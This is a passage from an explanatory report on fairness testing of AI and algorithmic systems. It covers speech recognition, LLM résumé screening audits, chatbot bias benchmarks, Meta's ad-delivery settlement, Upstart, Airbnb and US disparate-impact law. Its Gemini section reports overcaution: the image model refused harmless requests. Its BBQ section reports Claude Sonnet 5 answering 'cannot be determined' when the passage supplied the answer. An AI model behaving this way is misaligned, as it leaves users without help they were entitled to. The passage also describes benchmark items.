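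Part of the large effect may come from systems filling in the missing word. If someone says "she happy" and the system writes "she is happy", it has added one word to the two spoken, which gives a WER of 50%. The small effect of pronunciation is also uncertain, because the researchers used software to decide which clusters were shortened. Its labels matched one human annotator's 64% of the time and another's only 41% of the time. Random labeling errors would make the measured effect of shortening smaller than the real one.

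A larger training set did not solve the grammar problem. Two systems had the same design, but one was trained on 250 hours of speech and the other on 2,500. The overall word error rate was 56.4% with the smaller set and 55.3% with the larger one. The increase in errors associated with a missing "is" or "are" was 9.7 points with the smaller set and 13.6 with the larger one. Neither set was collected to represent African American English, so this result is evidence against simply adding more speech, not against adding recordings that contain the features a system gets wrong.

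### Sixteen speech systems over four years

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy gaps between accents were closing as speech systems grew. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average word error rate (WER).

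The average gap ranged from nine percentage points (between southern British and Irish speakers) to 26 points (between American speakers and speakers with a Vietnamese accent). The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a 10-point gap. In the other, the gap for Irish speakers widened back to its four-year average with the most recent releases.

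Progress was also uneven from one release to the next. On one test set, the WER for speakers with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS system than with the version of OpenAI's Whisper released just before it. MMS was a different product, designed to cover more than 1,000 languages, and a customer who stayed with one company might have seen steadier results. With only 16 systems, the researchers could also have missed a slow improvement. Still, larger systems and training sets did not eliminate the gaps, although some developers had hoped they would.

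Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers run before release. The technical reports for these systems described 61 evaluations on English speech, only 12 of which explicitly addressed accents. Developers always checked a standard American accent, so they would notice if a new version recognized it less accurately, but they could easily miss the same drop for a Ugandan or Vietnamese accent. Reporting word error rate separately for each accent would let developers find such a drop before customers did, though it would not improve a system by itself.

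## Tests of chatbots, résumé screening and image generators

People ask chatbots for medical advice, cover letters and bedtime stories, and few of the answers are right or wrong in the way that a loan decision or a face match is. Most researchers therefore test chatbots for discrimination by changing a name, or some other sign of group membership, and checking whether the output changes. In recent models the gaps between groups are mostly small, and some favour Black applicants and women. Other tests show that a model can treat groups equally because it fails to make distinctions that it should make.

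### Why the usual metrics fit badly

Most of the metrics used in lending compare a decision with what happened later, such as whether the borrower repaid. When a chatbot writes a cover letter, no later event shows what the letter should have said, so there is no true label from which to calculate a TPR, an FPR or a PPV.

Those metrics also describe a particular population. A lender can measure a gap among its own applicants, but a chatbot's users live in many countries and change from day to day. A gap measured among American students is weak evidence about the gap among Kenyan nurses. People also use chatbots for many tasks, and a model may treat men and women alike when it edits their emails but not when it recommends jobs to them.

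Demographic parity needs no true label, but someone still has to choose the target proportions. If a user asks for pictures of a CEO, the target could be half women, or it could be the share of women among chief executives where the user lives. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes this choice as an open question even for search engines.

A tester can avoid these problems by asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether to interview a candidate. The ordinary metrics then apply, but the result covers only that question.

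### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Anthis and colleagues go further and give four arguments that no large language model (LLM), the text-predicting model behind a chatbot, can meet the formal definitions of fairness in general.

Fairness through unawareness means keeping sensitive attributes, such as sex, out of a model's data. A lender can delete the column that records sex, but an LLM learns from ordinary writing, which is full of clues about who people are. For example, a sentence might say that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she was raised in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence nonsense, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil. LLMs can also guess a writer's age, sex and location from Reddit posts.

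A second argument is about the people who produce information. A search engine can treat San Francisco's coffee shops fairly by giving each a reasonable share of attention. But if someone asks a chatbot how to roast coffee beans, it can answer from what it learned on websites without sending visitors to any of them, so the websites get equal exposure only because they all get none.

The third argument is that the same model has to treat information differently depending on its use. A lender may want a model to ignore sex, while a doctor needs it to take pregnancy into account. Removing the information for the lender would harm the doctor's patients. Removing this information is also hard. Researchers tried to remove associations such as the one between "computer programmer" and men from simpler language models, but Gonen and Goldberg later showed that these attempts mostly hid the bias, which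 remained in the similarities between words.

Two fair models can make an unfair system when combined. Suppose a company hires only people who pass two screening models, and each model passes half the men and half the women. If both models pass the same men but no woman passes both, the company hires half the men and no women.

These arguments are good reasons to distrust a certificate saying that a model is fair, but they do not show that fairness is impossible in a particular use. Unawareness was already a weak safeguard in lending, so losing it matters little. The composition problem means that a company has to test its whole product, which it can do. The argument about different uses is the strongest, but an LLM reads the context of each request, so it could in principle consider sex in a medical question and ignore it in a loan application. Anthis and colleagues suggest that models may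 eventually follow a general instruction to apply the right standard in each context. They also acknowledge that they did not derive their claims mathematically or measure how closely a real model could satisfy a metric.

Their practical advice is to test models in specific settings. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that companies that supply models disclose whom they supply, and that companies that build products on those models run the tests, because they are closer to the users.

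### How a counterfactual test works

A counterfactual test gives a system two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, and compares the outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer for either input, because two résumés that are identical apart from the name should get the same answer.

Economists have long used such tests on employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models. They took 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer a phone interview.

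GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced these results:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both candidates | 22,628 |
| Yes only for the white-named candidate | 953 |
| Yes only for the Black-named candidate | 443 |
| Total | 24,024 |

The 22,628 pairs with matching answers reveal nothing about which group the model favours. A pair with two yeses adds one interview to each group's total, and a pair with two noes adds none. The gap therefore comes entirely from the other 1,396 pairs:

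(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

If race made no difference, those 1,396 pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses, with roughly 698 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in 20, so 186 is overwhelming evidence of a preference for white names. The matching pairs still affect the size of the gap because they count toward the total. With a tenth as many pairs, the same 510 extra interviews would be a gap of 21 points.

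### Résumé screening after 2023

The other 13 models in the audit came out between 2024 and April 2026, and none of them significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results do not survive a stricter test that allows for the number of models. The other four showed no clear gap. Models from the same company could differ a good deal:

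| Model | Released | Gap in interview rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | No clear gap |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. For comparison, a large field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters found that big US employers favoured white names by 1.6 points.

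Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' attempts to correct the models after initial training first reversed the old bias and then, as the methods improved, moved the models towards neutrality. That is plausible, but the audit did not vary the models' training, and its only model from before 2024 is GPT-3.5-turbo. Gao and colleagues do not regard the reversal as a success, since a screener that favours Black applicants because of their names also treats people unequally.

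The average gap understates how much names matter. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about one in seven. It favored the Black-named candidate in roughly 2,180 of those pairs and the white-named candidate in roughly 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, but applicants who lose interviews because of their names are still harmed.

An average for a racial group can also hide differences within it. Webster describes an experiment by An and colleagues in which several leading models gave women higher scores but gave Black men lower ones. An audit that compares all Black applicants with all white applicants could miss the bias against Black men if Black women's higher scores offset it. Gao and colleagues required the models to answer in one word, with any separate reasoning turned off, so a company that asks for a detailed assessment may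 get different results.

### Neutral because it cannot judge

A screener that ignored the résumé would pass any test that changes only the name. Webster looked for this problem in eight AI platforms that were free to use in 2025. The audit used three invented résumés, for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention, and compared scores under 18 names with the score when the name was removed.

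The quick version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked almost perfectly neutral. On the finance and human-resources résumés, adding a name left its average score unchanged for all six combinations of race and sex. Webster then submitted each résumé, without a name, for jobs it did not fit. These are the scores out of 100 for a job as a human-resources manager:

| Résumé | ChatGPT (quick version) | Grok (quick version) |
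|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Fraud prevention | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

Grok barely distinguished the suitable candidate from the unsuitable ones, so its neutrality towards names is weak evidence of fairness. A lottery would also produce equal selection rates. Grok's scores did, however, differ between the three résumés when each was submitted for its own job. Three résumés are a small sample for judging a product, and xAI has since released newer models.

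Webster's other results were mixed. Google's quick Gemini model scored the underqualified fraud-prevention résumé 8 to 24 points lower with a name than without one, whichever group the name suggested. The quick version of Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, marked white men down by about six points for the human-resources job.

An employer can guard against false neutrality by including unsuitable candidates in the test. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, using 100 invented candidates for five jobs. They added signs of sex, age, disability, language or place of residence to the candidates' résumés and used nine metrics to measure how a matching system's rankings changed. Most of the authors work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup.

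Changes in candidates' scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within tolerance. A metric that tracks how many places candidates move produced borderline warnings, and a metric of ranking quality produced one. Movement within a shortlist can matter, because someone who slips from second to ninth out of ten is still on it, but recruiters may never read that far. However, one of the warnings concerned the neutral résumés, to which the researchers had added no sign of group membership. A warning therefore justifies a closer look but does not prove discrimination.

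### Does ChatGPT answer differently depending on the user's name?

When a model is used in hiring, it evaluates people other than its user. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* examines what the company calls first-person fairness, meaning whether the chatbot treats its own users equally. ChatGPT can store a user's name, which often suggests sex or ethnicity. OpenAI tested six models on 66 tasks in nine domains, using names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

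The researchers could not just count right answers, so they had another language model compare the responses and look for patterns. For example, when asked for simple projects for "ECE", ChatGPT suggested early childhood education projects to a user named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to one named William. Either reading of "ECE" is reasonable, so the stereotype is visible only when the responses are compared.

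OpenAI found no difference in overall answer quality between groups. Users' names sometimes changed the answers, but fewer than 1% of those changes reflected a harmful stereotype. A rate that low can still affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. The rate also depends on ratings by a language model, which agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes but less often about racial ones.

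The study covered mainly English conversations and used names as the only sign of a user's background. Someone who never gives a name may still reveal their background through dialect or what they ask about. OpenAI continued to include a first-person fairness test in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the document in which it reports its tests of the new model.

### Models that answer "cannot be determined"

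Anthropic's system cards report results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a standard set of questions. In one question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the model has to identify who was forgetful. With no further information, the right answer is "unknown". Another version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember people's names, which makes the 22-year-old the right answer.

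The table shows the results that Anthropic published in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. A positive bias score means that a model's errors lean towards stereotypes, and a negative one means that they lean away:

| Model | Correct when the answer is given | Correct when it is unknown | Bias when given | Bias when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.1% | 97.5% | −0.67% | 1.41% |
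| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 98.6% | 1.93% | 0.52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | 99.9% | −1.37% | 0.07% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.6% | 100% | −1.61% | 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.5% | 99.9% | −1.80% | 0.10% |

All the bias scores are close to zero, but Sonnet 5's accuracy on the answerable questions was 16 points lower than that of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Almost all of the drop came from Sonnet 5 answering "cannot be determined" when the passage had supplied the answer. It did this slightly more often when the correct answer contradicted a stereotype, which is why its bias score turned positive.

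A model that always answered "cannot be determined" would show no bias and get every unanswerable question right, but it would get every answerable question wrong. Sonnet 5 is far from this, and Anthropic tested it without the reasoning step or standing instructions that a product may use. Still, the bias scores alone do not show the largest change between the two Sonnet models.

### When equal treatment is the wrong target

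Some questions have different correct answers for different groups. The US military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may consider only Jews for the job of executive director. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness research has paid too little attention to such cases. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

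They wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. Four benchmarks are descriptive, with questions that are answered by facts or law, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. The other four are normative, with questions that depend on values, such as which of two insults does more harm.

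Two scores summarise a model's answers:

Difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

Contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

For questions where the groups differ, A is the number of answers that pick the right group, B the number that pick the wrong group and C the number that say there is no difference. D and E are the numbers of times a model picks one group or the other when it should have treated them the same.

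A model that picks the right group in 700 of the 1,000 questions where the groups differ has a difference awareness of 0.70. If it also picks a group in 300 of the 1,000 questions where it should not, its contextual awareness is 700 / (700 + 300), which is also 0.70. Random guessing would score about a third on both. A model that never distinguishes between groups would score zero on difference awareness but could do very well on many older fairness tests.

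Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on older fairness tests, Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Telling a model to be fair usually made its difference awareness worse. The researchers tried four published prompts meant to reduce bias, one of which says it is "NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics". With such prompts, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation could switch to saying that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to report differences where there were none.

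The descriptive results are more convincing, because the accuracy of a statement about an occupation doesn't depend on one's view of fairness. Some of the normative questions have disputed answers. One asks whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black Americans working as management analysts, and "yes" is scored as correct. A model that answers "no" therefore loses marks over a political question rather than a factual error. Wang and colleagues accept that people may prefer other values, and advise against averaging the benchmarks together. The questions are also multiple choice and reflect mainly American or Western norms, so they may not predict how a chatbot behaves in a real conversation.

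Even when a difference between groups is real, a chatbot should not necessarily act on a guess about which group a user belongs to. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans when a chatbot should use African American English. Most preferred either mainstream American English or a setting that let them switch. They favoured mainstream English for emails and were more willing to let the chatbot adapt automatically in text messages. A chatbot that changed dialect in response to a typically Black name would take that choice away, while one that could write only mainstream English would treat everyone identically but leave some users without an option they wanted.

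### Gemini's image generator

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated pictures of people. Google had tuned it to show a wide range of people. Unlike training on more diverse data, this tuning was meant to control who appeared in the finished pictures.

Google's Gemini image generator drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reports that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Google stopped generating pictures of people about three weeks after the launch. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) apologised on Google's behalf and acknowledged that some of the images were inaccurate or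 even offensive.

Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* summarises the two causes Google gave: the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google said it had not meant Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

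The explanation fits what people saw but doesn't describe how the tuning worked. Anthis and colleagues point out that outsiders lacked the information to investigate, and that the link between a user's text and the finished picture was hard to trace. The incident is an example of the composition problem in a real product. A sensible instruction to vary the people in a picture, combined with a competent image model, can still produce a Black Nazi soldier if neither accounts for historical context.

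Despite the failure, showing a range of people is a reasonable response to some requests, such as "a doctor". A generator that always drew a white man for that request would mislead in a different way. For unclear requests, Wang and colleagues suggest offering the user several options, as Google Translate does with a Turkish sentence that can mean either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor".

Google began restoring pictures of people in August 2024 with a newer image model, Imagen 3, first for paying users and later for free users. To check whether a current generator has solved the problem, a tester would need both kinds of prompt, such as "a doctor" and "a German soldier in 1943". The first tests whether the generator draws nearly every doctor as a white man, and the second tests whether it repeats Gemini's mistake.

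## Company records and the law on fairness targets

Outsiders can find a gap between groups in a finished product, but they seldom know what the company did to close it. Meta, the online lender Upstart and the rental site Airbnb have each measured such gaps in a service already in use, and some of the figures are public. Meta came closest to the textbook remedy, because it agreed on a numerical fairness target with the US government and changed its system to meet it.

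### Meta's housing adverts

A landlord who advertises a flat on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget. Meta's algorithms then decide which members of that audience see the advert. Researchers found that this step could skew who saw an advert towards one race or sex even when the advertiser's choices were neutral.

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement on the same day. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex (disparate treatment) and affected groups differently (disparate impact). Meta denied any wrongdoing in the agreement that the Justice Department (2022) filed with the court. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed, and promised to build a system that would change who saw housing adverts. In January 2023 the department announced that the two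 sides had agreed on targets and that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026.

The result was the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It starts from the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one advert on Meta in the past 30 days. As *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* explains, the system then compares two ratios for each group g. An impression is one showing of an advert to one person:

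Eligible ratio = impressions of all adverts seen by eligible people in g / impressions of all adverts seen by all eligible people

Delivery ratio = impressions of this advert seen by people in g / all impressions of this advert

The variance is half the total difference between them:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If women account for half of the eligible impressions, and Meta shows an advert for a flat 620 times to women and 380 times to men, the variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12), or 12%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have had to show the advert to men instead of women 120 times. The metric is a version of demographic parity that counts impressions instead of people and takes its target proportions from the advertiser's own audience.

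Meta calculates the variance for sex and race separately. Users report their own sex, but Meta has to estimate their race from surnames and ZIP codes. For example, a common Hispanic surname and an address in a mostly Hispanic area each raise the estimated probability that a user is Hispanic. Meta sorts users into four categories (African American, Hispanic, white and other) and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

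If the variance is too high, the VRS changes Meta's bids. Adverts compete for each space on a user's screen, and the winner is the one with the highest total value:

Total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Suppose Meta bids $2 on a landlord's behalf to show an advert to a particular man, estimates a 3% chance that he will click, and gives the advert a quality score of 0.01. The advert's total value is 0.07 (2 × 0.03 + 0.01), so it loses to a rival worth 0.08. If the VRS raises the bid by a quarter, the total becomes 0.085 and the man sees the landlord's advert. The part of the system that chooses the adjustment receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not anyone's race or sex. It has learned from past adverts which adjustments tend to reduce the variance.

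### Targets and results

The settlement did not require a low variance for every advert. It required Meta to keep the variance under 10%, and under the stricter limit of 5%, for a certain share of housing adverts. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. The table combines the targets for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions with the results in two editions of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

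| Adverts within the limit | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for all adverts with at least 300 impressions, though in the first period it met one target, for race, by only 1.3 percentage points.

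These limits still allow large differences between groups. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, Meta can show an advert 60% to women and 40% to men and stay within the 10% limit. Men then get two thirds as many impressions as women, a ratio that would fail the four-fifths rule in hiring. Small groups have even less protection. If Black users account for 10% of the eligible impressions, an advert that never reaches a Black user has a variance of exactly 10%, provided that Meta spreads the missing impressions across the other groups. This would exceed the 5% limit, but for race Meta has to meet that limit on only 61% of the larger adverts.

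Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's to the first decimal place in every category. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic more than its underlying data, because Guidehouse worked from totals Meta supplied. Meta also proposed the firm and pays it, although the Justice Department had to approve the choice.

Guidehouse reported in June 2024 that Meta had left out some adverts that advertisers had labelled as both housing and another category, such as credit. A software fault had also made some samples of the eligible audience too small during the first half of January. Guidehouse recalculated the results and concluded that neither problem changed the verdict. It also built an artificial dataset to test Meta's method, and found that the results were sensitive to the probability threshold at which Meta counts a user as belonging to a racial group. Meta uses 50%, which Guidehouse considered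 reasonable because researchers and regulators often use that threshold.

The larger weakness is that the reports have no comparison group. They show how many adverts met the limits with the VRS switched on, but not how many would have met them without it.

### The same advert with and without the system

Basileal Imana and colleagues supplied the missing comparison in *External Evaluation*. The VRS switches on when an advertiser labels an advert as housing, so the researchers took six adverts unrelated to housing, including ones for golf, a hair product, universities and insurance, and ran each with and without the housing label. They spent $20 on each version over 24 hours and aimed it at people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. They repeated this on three audiences, separately for race and sex, which gave 36 pairs.

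The VRS worked by its own standard. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, the VRS brought it below 5%. For example, the Black share of the hair-product advert's audience fell from 60–65% to about 43%.

For sex, though, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the VRS. That is 83%, close to the 84.5% the settlement required for larger adverts. The sample was small and included no housing adverts, but the result suggests that Meta could have come near the target for sex by doing very little.

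The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios. They estimated the ratios from the average delivery of the adverts with the VRS, and adverts tend to look close to their own average. But this cannot explain why the hair-product advert's audience changed so much when the researchers added the label.

Adverts with the VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 different people rose by 12%. The researchers looked for levelling down in the hair-product advert, which they had expected to favour Black women. In four of six comparisons, the advert reached fewer people in both groups once the VRS was on, so the group that had been missing out gained nothing. This is a small test of a single advert, and the two versions ran on different audiences, which may have attracted different competition from other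 advertisers. It still shows that a system can meet its fairness target while showing the advert to fewer people in both groups.

Part of the problem is that the settlement measures how often an advert is seen, not how many people see it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers based on the same research, gives the example of an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Its variance is zero, so it counts as perfectly fair. The guide recommends counting the people an advert reaches and forbidding changes that lower the total.

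The targets also count every advert equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using public data on about 33,000 political adverts with 1.3 billion impressions in total. A platform allowed to miss the racial target on 19% of its adverts could choose the largest ones, which had 79% of all impressions in this data. The researchers did not find that Meta had done this, and political adverts may differ from housing ones, but Guidehouse could check by comparing the number of impressions for adverts that meet the target and adverts that miss it.

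The VRS had less effect where nobody had set a target. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced a plan to extend the system beyond housing, and the company later applied it to job and credit adverts. When the researchers relabelled the hair-product advert as a job or credit advert, its audience was still 55% to 60% Black, closer to the unlabelled result than to the housing-label result.

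The system did not cover other kinds of opportunity. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center sued Meta in Washington, DC over college adverts. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the group alleges that the company disproportionately steered adverts for for-profit colleges to Black users and adverts for public and non-profit colleges to white users.

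### After the oversight period

Public evidence about what Meta did after June 27, 2026 is limited. The Justice Department's page about the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports. The latest covers the period up to August 2024.

ConductAtlas (2026), a website that logs changes to companies' published policies, has copies of Meta's help page on special advert categories from late August 2026. The August 27 copy, from two months after oversight was due to end, still includes special instructions for housing advertisers. Meta therefore seems to have kept the housing label, which used to switch on the VRS. Neither source shows whether the label still switches on the VRS or whether Meta still meets the old targets.

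Any advertiser could repeat the paired test by Imana and colleagues to see whether the housing label still changes who sees an advert. The test doesn't require Meta's help, because it uses only tools open to any customer.

### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

Upstart uses machine learning to judge applicants for personal loans, and its model has considered their education and employment as well as their credit files. In 2019 the CFPB published results that the company had supplied. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower, and the company's tests found no gaps by race, sex or age that called for further analysis.

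In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested loans from Upstart for invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. The test used only a handful of invented applicants, so it cannot show how Upstart treated real ones. Later that year, however, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine its model.

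Relman Colfax, which published four reports between 2021 and 2024, found that Upstart approved Black applicants less often than white ones, by a margin too large to be chance and large enough to matter in practice. It then looked for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that would serve the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Relman Colfax and Upstart never agreed on how much less accurate such a model could be and still qualify.

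Invented figures show what the disagreement was about:

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| White applicants approved | 50% | 50% |
| Black applicants approved | 35% | 39% |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The alternative is slightly worse at ranking borrowers. But a model's measured accuracy depends on which borrowers are in the test, and the current model might score from 0.794 to 0.806 with different ones. The monitor considered an alternative viable if its loss of accuracy fell within this kind of uncertainty. Upstart objected that such a model is still less accurate. On a large volume of loans, even a small average loss of accuracy means more defaults or more good borrowers turned away.

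Upstart has a point about the statistics. A lender can test both models on the same borrowers, which removes much of the random variation, so it may be able to show that a difference of 0.003 is real even if each score alone is uncertain by twice as much. But a real difference can still be too small to matter. If a lender routinely accepts losses of that size for other reasons, such as using a cheaper data source or waiting another month to retrain, it is hard for it to argue that its business cannot accept the same loss for fairness. A more useful test would estimate the cost in defaults and compare it with costs the lender already tolerates.

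Upstart's evidence, unlike Meta's, comes from a controlled comparison. Two models scored the same past applications, so any difference in approvals is due to the models. The comparison cannot show how the additional applicants would have repaid, because nobody lent to them. The reports also contain no test of the monitor's approach on new applicants, because the monitorship ended with the disagreement unresolved.

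### Airbnb's booking gap

On Airbnb, hosts as well as algorithms can turn people away. In a 2015 field experiment, Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent requests to about 6,400 hosts from invented guests. Hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42% of requests from guests with distinctively Black names. The profiles were otherwise the same, so the names caused the difference.

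Airbnb later began measuring the gap itself through Project Lighthouse, which it started in 2020 with the civil rights group Color of Change. Airbnb estimates how others are likely to perceive a guest's race from the guest's first name and profile photograph, then calculates a booking success rate for each group. For discrimination by hosts, perceived race is arguably a better measure than the race guests report for themselves, since hosts can only react to what they see.

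For 2021 the company reported a success rate of 94.1% for guests whom people would perceive as white and 91.4% for those whom people would perceive as Black. This 2.7-point gap means that Black guests' attempts failed nearly one and a half times as often as white guests' attempts (8.6% compared with 5.9%).

The eight-point gap from 2015 and the gap of under three points from 2021 are not directly comparable. The experiment used new profiles without reviews and measured individual hosts' answers, while Airbnb's figure covers real guests, many of whom have reviews or book places that need no approval from the host. Between the two measurements, Airbnb also encouraged instant booking and, from 2018, stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph until they had accepted the booking, and travel changed during the pandemic.

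Even clean annual figures could not separate these causes. Airbnb could separate them by introducing a change for a random half of its listings first and comparing the halves. Hosts make many of the decisions, so a fairness constraint on a model or better training data would not address the whole gap. Removing the photograph from the decision at least takes away one thing a prejudiced host reacts to, although a first name can still reveal a lot.

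### Why separate thresholds are risky in US law

Suppose a lender approves Black applicants who score at least 0.60 but requires 0.65 from white applicants. A white applicant who scores 0.62 can say that the lender refused the loan because of race. Refusing a loan because of race is disparate treatment, even if the lender meant to correct an injustice. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

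A lender can search for a less discriminatory model by training many models without race as an input, then checking how each would treat past applicants of different races. Models can be about equally accurate and still approve different people, since one may rely more on the length of a person's credit history and another on rent payments. If the lender picks the model with the smaller racial gap in approvals, it still applies one model and one threshold to every applicant. The search also prepares the lender for the last step of a disparate-impact claim, which concerns less harmful alternatives.

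The Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* supports this distinction. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had done well. The Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the candidates who had passed, since it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. A lender that compares models before using one is in a similar position to an employer still designing its exam.

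The comparison is open to challenge. The lender in this example chooses a model because of its effect on racial groups, and in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) the Court defined intentional discrimination as acting "because of" an effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A defender can reply that the purpose is to avoid unnecessary harm and that no applicant had a right to the other model.

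The argument is harder to make when the training itself uses race. Wilms and Heitz showed that a model trained under a fairness constraint can apply different thresholds to different groups without receiving their race. Meta's VRS raises a similar issue, because it adjusts bids to move delivery towards whichever group an advert is missing. The Justice Department welcomed this in 2023, but a government more suspicious of racial targets might not.

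### The dispute over disparate impact

Companies have a reason to look for fairer models only if someone may hold them responsible for an unnecessary gap. In 2026 the federal government largely gave up that role. In April the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In August the FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims under federal antidiscrimination law (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did in the Rite Aid case.

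One of the three parts of the federal argument is about wording. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, it relied on phrases in the Fair Housing Act that refer to the effects of an action. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase and only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics.

President Trump argued in a 2025 executive order that companies that fear disparate-impact claims will balance their decisions by race to avoid them. This is a reasonable worry about a badly designed fairness target, since a lender can pass the four-fifths rule by making worse decisions.

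Supporters of the change also argue that a law conflicts with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection if it pushes companies to pay attention to race. Justice Antonin Scalia raised this possibility in *Ricci*, but the Court did not decide the question.

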